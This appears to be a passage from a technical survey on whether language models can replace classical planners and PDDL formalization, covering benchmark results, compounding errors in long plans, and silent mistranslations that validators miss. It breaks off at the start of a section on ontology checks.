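| Domain | The task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
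|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
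| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any single planner, including DecStar, which solved 227. GPT-5 matched LAMA at 204. Earlier language models solved far fewer of these tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

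The language models did best where a plan repeats one pattern many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner. The planners did clearly better in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic. Sokoban is hard because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the goal unreachable. Miconic needs almost no search, because the elevator can take the passengers one at a time in any order. But its plans are long, with up to 1,438 actions in LAMA's solutions, so Gemini's nine failures there may come from errors in tracking the state partway through.

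The overall lead of 11 tasks is too small to be strong evidence. Someone who ran all three planners would have solved at least 253 tasks, the total from taking the best planner in each domain. This would also have taken far less computing power. A planner uses one processor core and typically finishes within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

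### What the random strings tested

Readers can guess what an action does from a name like `unstack`. If the names are replaced with arbitrary strings, `(cup-at cup1 hall)` might become `(xq7 m2v k9t)`, and a model has to work out what `xq7` means from the action schemas alone. Classical planners work the same way whatever the names are, as the systematicity argument requires.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to it, losing 14 of its 245 tasks. GPT-5 lost 53 of 205, DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 of 157, and GPT-4.1 lost all 20. Gemini also wrote many more reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) on disguised tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536.

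A model might still recognize a disguised famous puzzle and recall how to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini's written reasoning for this and found that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

With the names disguised, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 141 to 134 in the four domains it didn't recognize and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. If recognition explained the good scores, the drop should have been much larger in the unrecognized domains. Small differences between domains mean little here, because each model had only one attempt per task. In Transport, for instance, Gemini solved four more tasks with the names disguised, which is probably chance. The totals are still good evidence that Gemini can plan from unfamiliar symbols.

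### Mixed results from newer tests

Other recent tests don't all agree. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig particular blocks out of separate towers and stack them. The shortest plan has a simple formula:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here n is the number of goal blocks, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. Removing each covering block takes two actions, and so does stacking each goal block except the lowest, which is already on the table. If three goal blocks have four, two and zero blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions.

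Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, where stacking alone takes at least 198 actions. LAMA had difficulty at about 25 goal blocks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved nothing within its 60-second limit. When Bohnet and colleagues turned the tasks into abstract graph puzzles, Gemini still found shortest plans but began to fail sooner.

These results are impressive, but the formula shows that the tasks need little search. A model only has to clear each goal block and then stack the blocks without making mistakes. When two goal blocks shared a tower, this procedure no longer gave the shortest plan, and Gemini's plans became about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's plans on the simpler tasks as almost perfectly optimal, which is hard to reconcile with their report that it solved about 58% of those tasks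 and only 21% optimally.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports much lower scores. On 600 disguised Blocksworld tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2% without a planner and Claude 4.6 solved 60.5%. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be so much worse than o1-preview, which had solved 52.8% of such tasks two years earlier. Developers can set how much a model reasons, and GPT-5.2 probably did little or no reasoning before it answered.

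*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, concludes that a classical planner is still necessary. On average, only 3.55 actions of a model's plan could be carried out, while the shortest plans averaged 9.47 actions. But the 3.55 average includes several small models, and more than a third of the 16,000 attempts produced no plan that the study's program could read.

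In their detailed results, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 0% on Blocksworld tasks in English with one worked example. The three also have identical values on every other measure, including an average of 12.85 edits to repair a plan. Three different models are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes, so the program probably misread their answers. GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task when an English prompt asked the models to keep track of the state, and also when the tasks were in PDDL. Claude solved 90% of the PDDL tasks.

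Even the newest models have clear limits outside PDDL. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about topological relations. On the easy puzzles, it scored 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%.

### From PDDL to English

Corrêa and colleagues gave their models PDDL files. Someone had already chosen the predicates, listed every precondition and effect, and written down the complete starting state, so the models only had to find a valid sequence of actions. Their success weakens the case for a separate search program, but it is little evidence of whether an agent can plan from free-text facts.

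Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested that question more directly with 50 tasks written in both PDDL and English. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the 40 solvable tasks when it had to write the whole plan in advance. Making models reason in steps raised some scores by up to 20 points, but none of these gains were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A method that explores many possible continuations used over ten times as many tokens as a plain request, without a clear benefit.

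When the model acted step by step through tools, its success rate fell to 40% at best. It could check the current state repeatedly, within a generous limit on calls, but a single action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

This drop must come from how the agents behaved, because acting step by step can't be inherently harder under these rules. An agent could fetch the task description, write the same plan as before and carry it out one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this formally. The agents changed the world far more often than they looked at it, and most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions weren't met.

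These figures probably understate what current models can do, because some of the four models were small or old. On the other hand, the English descriptions were much more complete than, say, a hotel's instructions to its waiters would be. They gave every action's requirements and effects in full, so the models didn't have to supply missing facts.

### When a solver still helps

If a model can do the search itself, a solver is worth adding only for some kinds of problem. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tried to find out which by having GPT-4o answer questions from five datasets, either by reasoning in words or by writing a program for a solver to run.

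- On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o got 94.6% right in words and did worse with a solver.
- GSM-Reversed hides one of the inputs and supplies the final answer. Reasoning in words was slightly better, with 90.3% against 87.8% for the best solver method.
- GSM-Hard uses the original problems with much larger numbers. Here the solver won, with 78.0% against 69.1%.
- ZebraLogic contains puzzles about who lives in which house. The solver raised the average score from 28.2% to 71.7%, and from 8.9% to 62.1% on the hard puzzles.
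- EntailmentBank asks for the steps that lead from known facts to a conclusion, in everyday language. GPT-4o scored 81.8% in words and only 27.4% with a solver.

The house puzzles show why search matters. Two houses with two features, such as owner and pet, have (2!)² = 4 possible arrangements, while six houses with six features have (6!)⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A solver tries a value, follows its consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, but GPT-4o tended to make one deduction after another without backtracking. EntailmentBank is difficult for a different reason, which is that its arguments often depend on unstated common knowledge. GPT-4o could use this knowledge when it reasoned in words but often left it out of its program.

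He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem has a large search space and few unstated facts. This rule is sensible, but the point at which a solver starts to help has shifted since GPT-4o. The solver's advantage on the house puzzles also depended on a worked example in the prompt. Without one, it averaged only 38.1%.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, repeated the comparison for planning, using newer models. Their system uses formalization, and a classical planner finds the plan. The language model then reads error messages from the planner and a validator, and uses specialized prompts to repair the files, up to four times. It uses another prompt to translate the final plan back into English. The table gives the average success rate on four kinds of PlanBench task.

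| Model | Model alone | With PDDL and a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

The planner helps the two weaker models a lot but makes no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which solves nearly everything without it. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5-mini but scored far lower without the planner, which suggests that it did little reasoning before answering. A developer who wants fast, cheap answers from a model may therefore still gain a lot from a planner.

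These scores are less exact than those of Corrêa and colleagues because GPT-5-mini, not VAL, judged the plans. When GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rates for the model alone varied by 6.8 points on average. The gains of 15 points or more are probably real, but a difference as small as Gemini 3 Flash's can't be detected with this much variation.

Adding a planner can also make results worse. On hard Sokoban tasks with long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% alone to 20% with the planner, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5 rose from 34% to 40%. Pushing a box along a corridor is easy for a planner, so most of the new failures probably came from mistakes in the PDDL that the models wrote.

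### Small errors in long plans

With 50 cups, the robot from the two-cup task needs 199 actions: a pickup, a trip, a drop and a return for each cup, without the last return. Suppose that a model gets each action right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. The chance that a plan of t actions contains no error is then

pᵗ

If errors at each step are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 13% chance of completing a 200-step plan without a mistake. That chance rises to 82% with 99.9% accuracy per step, and to 98% with 99.99%.

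Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given probability s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A plan with an even chance of success can be 69 steps long at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps long at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points therefore allows a plan ten times longer. This helps explain how planning scores could rise so suddenly between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, although better search must have contributed too.

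Real models don't satisfy the assumptions. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number, and adds each word's number to a running total as the word comes up. Almost every model they tested got the first step right nearly every time. But without intermediate reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns.

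The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, so the formula with a fixed p would have overestimated their performance. The length of the text was part of the cause, but the models also did worse after seeing their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the more new ones the models made, and this happened with larger models too.

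Reasoning models did not have this weakness. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. Models can also notice and correct mistakes before they write the final plan, so the simple formula is too pessimistic.

The tests by Corrêa and colleagues support the same conclusion. GPT-5's longest valid plan in those tests, for an elevator, had 1,729 actions. If each action independently had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance of getting all of them right would be about 1 in 35 million. We can't estimate GPT-5's true accuracy from one success picked from many attempts, but 99% is clearly far too low for this kind of plan.

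Errors can also share a cause. For example, a model's understanding of `gripper-free` may determine whether it gets all 50 pickups right or all 50 wrong. If the whole plan depended on that one interpretation, a 99% chance of interpreting it correctly would give a 99% chance of a valid plan of any length. The actual chance of a valid 200-step plan could therefore be well above 13%, but it can be determined only by testing.

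### Why a high score is not soundness

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu failed on 126. When a classical planner runs out of time or memory, it returns nothing, so the user knows it has failed. A language model may instead return a plausible 300-action plan whose 140th action is impossible. A system is sound only if every plan it returns is valid, regardless of how many tasks it solves.

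Bohnet and colleagues saw this difference as their tasks grew. LAMA found no plans beyond a certain task size. Gemini 3 Pro entered what they call a zone of instability, in which it solved one large task perfectly and failed on the next. Someone with only the model's plan could not tell from the task's size whether the plan was correct.

More testing can't close this gap. Even if a model passed 3,000 tests without an error, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tasks, and only for tasks like those in the test.

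The practical remedy is still to pair the model with a validator, as Kambhampati and colleagues proposed. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, write complete plans for 102 Blocksworld tasks. A program checked each plan, and if it was invalid, the model started again from scratch. With a limit of three minutes per task, this loop solved 63.7% of the tasks, usually by the second attempt. Fast Downward solved 85.3%.

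They also let the model try out one action at a time in a simulator and see the resulting state. This raised the success rate only to 66.7% and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task. The model also failed in a new way, giving up on six tasks because it judged them impossible, although it had found valid plans for four of them without the simulator.

A plan validator can't catch that kind of mistake, because there is no plan to check. A planner with enough time and memory can, by searching every reachable state. If someone asks the robot to hold both cups at once, a planner can go through all 16 reachable states, find that none satisfies the goal and report that no plan exists. Language models have been poor at recognizing impossible tasks. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible, o1-preview recognized only 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan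 for 54. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models recognized impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts.

For solvable tasks, though, strong language models have made the planner optional in many domains. Designers still need predicates, because VAL can't check a plan against a free-text description.

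## Does meaning survive translation from text into predicates?

A designer who wants VAL to check an agent's plans needs a PDDL description, but the people who know the task usually describe it in English. In formalization, a language model translates the English into PDDL. Current models do this almost perfectly when the English states every fact and an expert has already written the domain. They do worse when the text leaves out what every reader knows, and neither a planner nor a validator can detect some of the resulting errors.

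### From English to a plan and back

The usual procedure comes from *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). An expert first writes the domain file, with its predicates and action schemas. The system then takes four steps:

1. The language model reads an English description of one problem, together with an example that shows a different problem in both English and PDDL.
2. It writes the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.
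3. A classical planner reads both files and looks for a plan.
4. The language model turns the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. In Blocksworld, the system solved 90% of the tasks, while GPT-4 alone solved 30%. In a cocktail-mixing domain, the system solved every task and GPT-4 alone solved none. Without the example in the first step, the system solved no tasks in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a predicate called `empty` and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

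Even with the example, the system solved none of the floor-painting tasks. GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were adjacent, so the robots in the file could not move and the planner found no plan.

That is one of three ways a translation can fail, which Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, treat as separate problems that need different tools:

- **Invalid syntax.** The file has a missing bracket or an undeclared predicate, and the parser rejects it.
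- **An unsolvable problem.** The file is well formed, but no sequence of actions reaches the goal, so the planner returns nothing.
- **A changed meaning.** The file describes a solvable problem, but not the one in the text. The planner returns a plan and the validator accepts it.

Designers can rule out invalid syntax. In *DUPLEX* (2026), the language model only extracts the facts, and an ordinary script inserts them into PDDL templates. An expert supplies the domain here too. If the model misses an important starting fact, the planner finds no solution and the system detects the error. But many other omissions make a problem easier instead of impossible.

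### One missing line

The English version of the two-cup task says that the robot can pick up a cup if its gripper is empty. It doesn't say that the gripper is full afterwards, because nobody needs to hear that. Suppose that a language model translates the sentence faithfully and leaves `(not (gripper-free))` out of the effects of `pick`. A planner that looks for the shortest plan now returns the five-action plan with a single trip:

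```
(pick cup1 kitchen)
(pick cup2 kitchen)
(move kitchen hall)
(drop cup1 hall)
(drop cup2 hall)
```

The validator finds that all 11 preconditions and both goal atoms are true, so it accepts the plan. The real robot picks up the first cup but then can't pick up the second.

Other omissions from the same file have different results:

| What the translation leaves out | What the planner returns | Does the user get a warning? |
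|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket | An error message | Yes |
| `(gripper-free)` in the starting state | No plan | Yes |
| `(holding ?c)` in the effects of `pick` | No plan, because the robot can never drop anything | Yes |
| `(not (gripper-free))` in the effects of `pick` | The five-action plan | No |
| `(gripper-free)` in the preconditions of `pick` | The five-action plan | No |
| `(cup-at cup2 hall)` in the goal | A three-action plan that leaves the second cup behind | No |
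| `(not (cup-at ?c ?r))` in the effects of `pick` | The correct seven-action plan | No, and here it does no harm |

The table follows a simple rule, which holds for any domain whose preconditions and goals only require atoms to be true, never false. Leaving out a starting fact, or an effect that makes an atom true, can only remove valid plans. Leaving out a precondition, a goal, or an effect that makes an atom false can only add them. Any plan from the original domain still works in this looser version because, after every action, all the atoms that were true in the original are still true, perhaps with some extra ones, so each precondition still holds. A solvable task therefore stays solvable, and the planner reports no failure.

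"No plan" isn't a perfect warning either, because the user can't tell whether the task is really impossible or the text was mistranslated, but at least the robot does nothing.

### How often the meaning changes

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure the gap between solvable and correct files on a large scale. They built 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems from three standard domains. Some descriptions listed every fact, such as which block was on which, and others summarized, for example by asking the robot to turn each stack upside down.

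Judging the translations was the hard part. A check that only tests whether a planner can solve a file accepts files unrelated to the description. Comparing the text of two files rejects correct answers, because the same problem can be written in PDDL in many ways. In the two-cup task, for instance, adding `(gripper-free)` to the goal doesn't change the problem, since the gripper must be empty once both cups are in the hall. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that first adds all such implied atoms to both goals. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and atoms and tests whether the graphs match, regardless of object names.

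GPT-4o's files were well formed in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The low score probably exaggerates the loss of meaning, because a large share of the errors came from type declarations, which GPT-4o kept adding although the domains didn't use types. Ignoring these declarations made its accuracy much higher.

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) made the task harder by having models write the domain file too. They used descriptions at three levels of naturalness. The most artificial spelled out every precondition and effect, almost like PDDL in English, and the most natural gave general rules, as a person would. In their example, a very natural description wouldn't mention that picking up a block leaves the hand no longer empty, an omission similar to the missing line above.

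On the most artificial Blocksworld descriptions, GPT-4o wrote 64 solvable pairs of files out of 100, and 60 of the resulting plans were correct. When it planned directly, it got 33 right. Scores fell as the descriptions became more natural. People who read that a block is on top of a stack know that nothing is on that block, but the models often failed to infer the predicate `clear`, which made the problem unsolvable or the plan wrong.

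Huang and Zhang checked one plan per problem, not the files themselves, and found that only four of GPT-4o's 64 solvable problems led to a wrong plan. That looks far better than the result in *Planetarium*, but a faulty file can still produce a correct plan, as the last row of the table shows, and the fault may only matter in a later task.

Current models do much better under favorable conditions. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had two open models build each problem through tool calls, declaring objects, facts and goals step by step. A program rejected any declaration that didn't fit the domain, such as a fact about an unknown object. Before solving, the model had to check the finished problem against the description. Over 2,550 problems, some with more than 350 declarations, 98% to 100% of the translations matched the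 reference exactly. However, the models had little to infer, because they were given the domain file and the descriptions came from templates.

The distance between the two notations also matters. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) covers the task of finding a series of reactions that leads to a target molecule. Three recent models, including GPT-5.2, solved every problem when they translated in stages, but solved none when they had to go directly to PDDL from SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on each stage separately, but failed even with staged translation because small errors added up.

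### Checking the plan against the original text

Many systems send the planner's error messages back to the language model and let it try again. This helps with invalid syntax and unsolvable problems, but not with a translation that changes the task's meaning, because that produces no error message. Retrying could even introduce such a change. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* describes a loop that stops as soon as the planner can solve the problem. Its prompts instruct the model to preserve the task's meaning, but the loop would also stop if the model made the problem solvable by dropping a difficult goal.

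PDDLCoder adds a check that doesn't depend on the generated files. A language model receives an English description and writes both PDDL files, using tools to edit them, check their syntax and run a planner. It can also call a second prompt to review the plan. This prompt includes the English description, the action names and the plan, but not the PDDL. In one domain, a robot sorts colored rings onto pegs, and the generated files often let the robot move a ring that is underneath another. The description doesn't rule this out, but the review can flag it as physically impossible.

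Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 problems from four domains. The descriptions left out all predicates, preconditions and effects. A simulator based on hidden, correct PDDL then executed each plan. All the methods below used the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Method | Invalid files | No plan | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
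| PDDLCoder without plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 (68.9%) |
| Best earlier formalization method | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| Best direct planning method | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |

The column of failed plans matters most here, because planners and validators miss those errors. When a language model reviewed each plan against the text, 9 of the 104 plans that PDDLCoder returned were wrong (about 9%). Without that review, 28 of 101 were wrong (28%), which is no better than the 25% for direct planning. So without the review, the planner's guarantee did not make a returned plan more trustworthy.

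This complicates the case for predicates, because language models that judge plans offer no formal guarantee. The reviewer's quality also varies a lot between models. With Gemma 4 31B, 31 of 96 plans failed, and with a small Qwen model, 49 of 60 did. Review raised the success rate on the ring puzzle from 40% to 93%, but on the Tower of Hanoi the rate was 75% with review and 85% without it.

Each method had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little. A language model also renamed the actions to suit the simulator, and this step went wrong for about 2% of correct plans. Neither limitation is large enough to explain the difference between 9 failures and 28.

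### Adding one sentence

Real instructions often come with an extra condition. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 such conditions for Blocksworld and 100 for CoinCollector, a game in which an agent searches a house for a coin. The conditions average about 16 words.

Some conditions change only the starting state or the goal, which takes a small edit. Others restrict the steps in between, such as a rule that whenever the robot moves the red block, it must move the yellow block next. A PDDL precondition can test only the current state, which does not record the last move. The translator therefore has to invent a predicate for "the red block has just moved", set and clear it in the right actions, and make the other actions depend on it.

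Adding a single condition often halved the success rate. Even the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, lost around 30%. Formalization had been robust to disguised names, but with a condition added, its success rate on disguised tasks fell by two-thirds or more. Direct planning did better overall than formalization, both with and without the conditions. The models could revise their code up to three times after an error message, and the remaining errors were mostly in meaning. If a translation leaves out the condition, the planner solves the original problem.

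Huang and colleagues judged the plans, not the code, so a faulty translation could have passed by luck. They checked 20 samples, found no such case and called the rate negligible. But with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

PDDL3 did consistently worse than ordinary PDDL, even though this version of PDDL has special syntax for conditions of this kind. This was mostly because the models made more syntax errors in PDDL3. They have probably seen very little of it in training.

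### Short descriptions of large problems

In most tests, each English sentence corresponds to one line of PDDL. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* that people don't describe large problems this way. A single sentence can state that there are 10,000 blocks and that all the even-numbered ones are in one stack, but the PDDL version needs tens of thousands of lines.

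The first test used long descriptions that listed every fact, and the models were also given the domain file. Gemini 3 Flash translated Blocksworld problems perfectly up to 100 blocks, although at least 80% of the plans it wrote directly failed with just 30 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, a weaker model, translated only 30% of the problems correctly at 100 blocks. Its accuracy returned to 100% when it received one sentence at a time and wrote one line for each, so its errors had come from the length of the text, not its meaning.

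They then wrote 270 problems in four domains whose descriptions stay about the same length however large the problem gets. They describe the results somewhat inconsistently, saying in the introduction that even the best models lost more than half their accuracy but calling those models robust in the results section. In a domain about serving sandwiches to children, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly translated 80% and 90% of the problems with 300 children, respectively, but neither could finish with 1,000.

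Their remedy is to have the model write a program that writes the PDDL. For a version of the two-cup task with 50 cups, the main part could look like this:

```
cups  = [f"cup{i}" for i in range(1, 51)]
start = ["(robot-at kitchen)", "(gripper-free)"]
start += [f"(cup-at {c} kitchen)" for c in cups]
goal  = [f"(cup-at {c} hall)" for c in cups]
```

These four lines produce 52 starting facts and 50 goals, and changing one number extends the problem to 5,000 cups. With this method, the strongest models got every problem right at every size in the main test, and the weaker model improved. On large problems in two of the domains, writing PDDL directly took 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens.

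A program makes some errors less likely and others more likely. The model can't lose its place in a list of a thousand facts, but one mistake in a loop affects the whole problem. In Python, `range(1, 51)` stops at 50. If the model writes `range(1, 50)`, the program creates only 49 cups, and the planner returns a valid plan that leaves the last cup in the kitchen and has 195 actions instead of 199. Jiang and colleagues found errors of this sort in the sandwich domain, where all the mistakes they examined in Qwen's programs were in the loop that assigns children to tables. Putting a child at the wrong table wouldn't normally make the problem unsolvable, so a planner wouldn't detect the error.

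### Does the choice of formal language matter?

Text can be translated into many formal languages besides PDDL, and some evidence on these comes from logic puzzles. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven language models translate two sets of reasoning problems into four formal languages. Translating into first-order logic, which has quantifiers for "every" and "some", led to the right answer 65.3% of the time on average, compared with 45.8% for Pyke, a language of if-then rules.

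The other two were answer set programming, another rule language, which scored 53.9%, and a second version of first-order logic, in the notation of the Python library NLTK, which scored 60.4%. The same theorem prover solved both versions of first-order logic, so the five-point difference between them can only come from the notation, if it is real. It is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. The ranking also changed from model to model. For DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model in the test, answer set programming came first with 88.8%.

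The best language also depends on the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, compared three languages with GPT-4. On ProofWriter, which contains facts and rules like those about Bob being big and rough, first-order logic scored 95.5% and Boolean satisfiability 63.8%. (Boolean satisfiability states a problem as constraints on true-or-false variables.) On LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about putting objects in order, the ranking was reversed:

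| Language | Solver could run the translation | Answer correct when it ran | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 32.0% | 88.8% | 42.0% |
| Logic programming | 74.3% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| Boolean satisfiability | 93.7% | 94.7% | 90.0% |

The overall scores match what you get if every translation the solver couldn't run is scored as a random guess, which is right one time in five. First-order logic and logic programming have similarly poor overall scores, but they fail differently. Two-thirds of the first-order logic translations didn't run, so the user would know they had failed. Most of the logic programming translations ran, but more than half of those gave a wrong answer, which is much worse for an agent that has to act on the result.

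GPT-4 scored 96.0% on a mixture of three datasets when it chose the formal language for each problem, compared with 79.7% when it always used first-order logic. Choosing well is therefore worth the small effort, at least for a model of that generation. But these were logic puzzles, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to planning.

### Translating the plan as well

All these methods translate the task and leave the planning to a solver. A developer who already has a plan in English can translate that too and check it. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models turn each plan and its task into a Kripke structure, which is a set of states, each labeled with the atoms true in it, along with the permitted steps between them. The models also wrote the goal in linear temporal logic, which can express claims about what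 happens over time. For the two cups, the goal would be

F(cup1 in hall ∧ cup2 in hall)

where F means "at some point". A program called NuSMV then checks whether the formula holds for the structure. This is called model checking.

On a simplified set of PlanBench tasks, GPT-5 correctly classified 95.9% of the plans as valid or invalid this way. That excludes the 6.9% of cases in which NuSMV couldn't read the translation, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o was also more accurate without the formal check, at 80.4% compared with 52.1% with it.

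So for these tasks, translation introduced more errors than model checking removed. Ramani and colleagues argue that the formal version is still valuable because a direct verdict has no guarantee. But they also found translations that passed the check without fully matching what the plan was meant to do, and in those cases the guarantee doesn't show that the plan does what was intended. The formula above also accepts a plan that brings both cups to the hall and then picks one up again, because it only requires both cups to have been in the hall at some point, whereas a planning task requires the goal to hold at the end.

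### Was the ambiguity there all along?

Supporters of formalization can answer much of this by pointing out that the English text never said that the gripper fills up, so an agent that plans directly from the text has to supply the same fact. If the agent gets that fact wrong, people have no file to check for the mistake. Translation makes the model commit to one reading before the robot moves, and people can inspect that reading. Huang and colleagues make this argument despite reporting poor results for formalization.

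The reply is right about ambiguity. A PDDL file specifies whether a cup in the gripper counts as "in the hall". If that definition is wrong, someone can correct it once in the file, and the correction applies to every later plan.

People can also test a file without reading PDDL. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) studies a method in which users supply plans that should work and plans that should fail. Anyone who has seen the robot could list the five-action plan as one that should fail, and the error would show when the faulty domain accepted it. Repairing the domain is harder. The best open model scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 means a perfect set of repairs, compared with 0.49 for an older symbolic method. But its repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in the hardest domain. Because a program runs the tests,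 these failures are at least visible.

The reply answers the experiments less well, because translation also adds errors that weren't in the text. GPT-5 judged plans better before it translated them, and the models that Huang and colleagues tested mostly planned better without PDDL. Inspection also has limits, because a reviewer can question an ambiguous line but easily overlook a missing one, such as `(not (gripper-free))`, which readers tend to assume is there. An error in the file also affects every plan, whereas a model that rereads the text each time may get it right the next time.

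Formalization needs a check from outside the file, such as a test plan, a simulator or the original text. The English version of the two-cup task contains one, because it says that the robot can carry one cup at a time. Someone can turn that sentence into the claim that g + h₁ + h₂ is always 1, which the faulty `pick` violates. This makes the sentence worth keeping, even though a correct set of actions already guarantees it and a translator could leave it out as redundant. The test works best if a different person or model writes it, since a translator who has misunderstood the gripper may well make the same mistake in the test.

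## Is an ontology a reliable judge of an agent's answers?

A check on a translated file works best when whoever wrote the check doesn't share the translator's misunderstandings. An ontology seems to meet that condition when experts in the field wrote it before the agent made any mistakes. Its axioms also define terms like "cup" and "room", so supporters expect a program to catch a language model's errors by comparing the model's output with the ontology. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti treat their engine ontology as the truth, and their program prompts the language model to correct any statement that conflicts with it. But they simulated the corrections by hand, so their demonstration doesn't show that a model would improve.

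An ontology check can miss wrong answers, and it can also flag correct ones, which an agent may then replace with wrong ones. Most of the evidence on how often these errors happen comes from agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of three-part statements such as "Dublin, type, city". The agent translates an English question into the query language SPARQL, so the task is closely related to formalization. The query can run without an error and still answer a different question from the one asked.

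### How axioms become checks

As the jug example showed, a program can use a domain axiom either to infer a missing type or to report an error. The World Wide Web Consortium's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), which gives the standard definition of domain and range axioms, leaves this choice to each application.

Orzechowski and colleagues built a checker. It works out which class each item in a query must belong to and compares this with the domain, range and disjointness axioms. It also flags any class or property that the ontology doesn't declare. They illustrate the possible outcomes with a small invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and no person is a city:

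| Question | What the agent's query looks up | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
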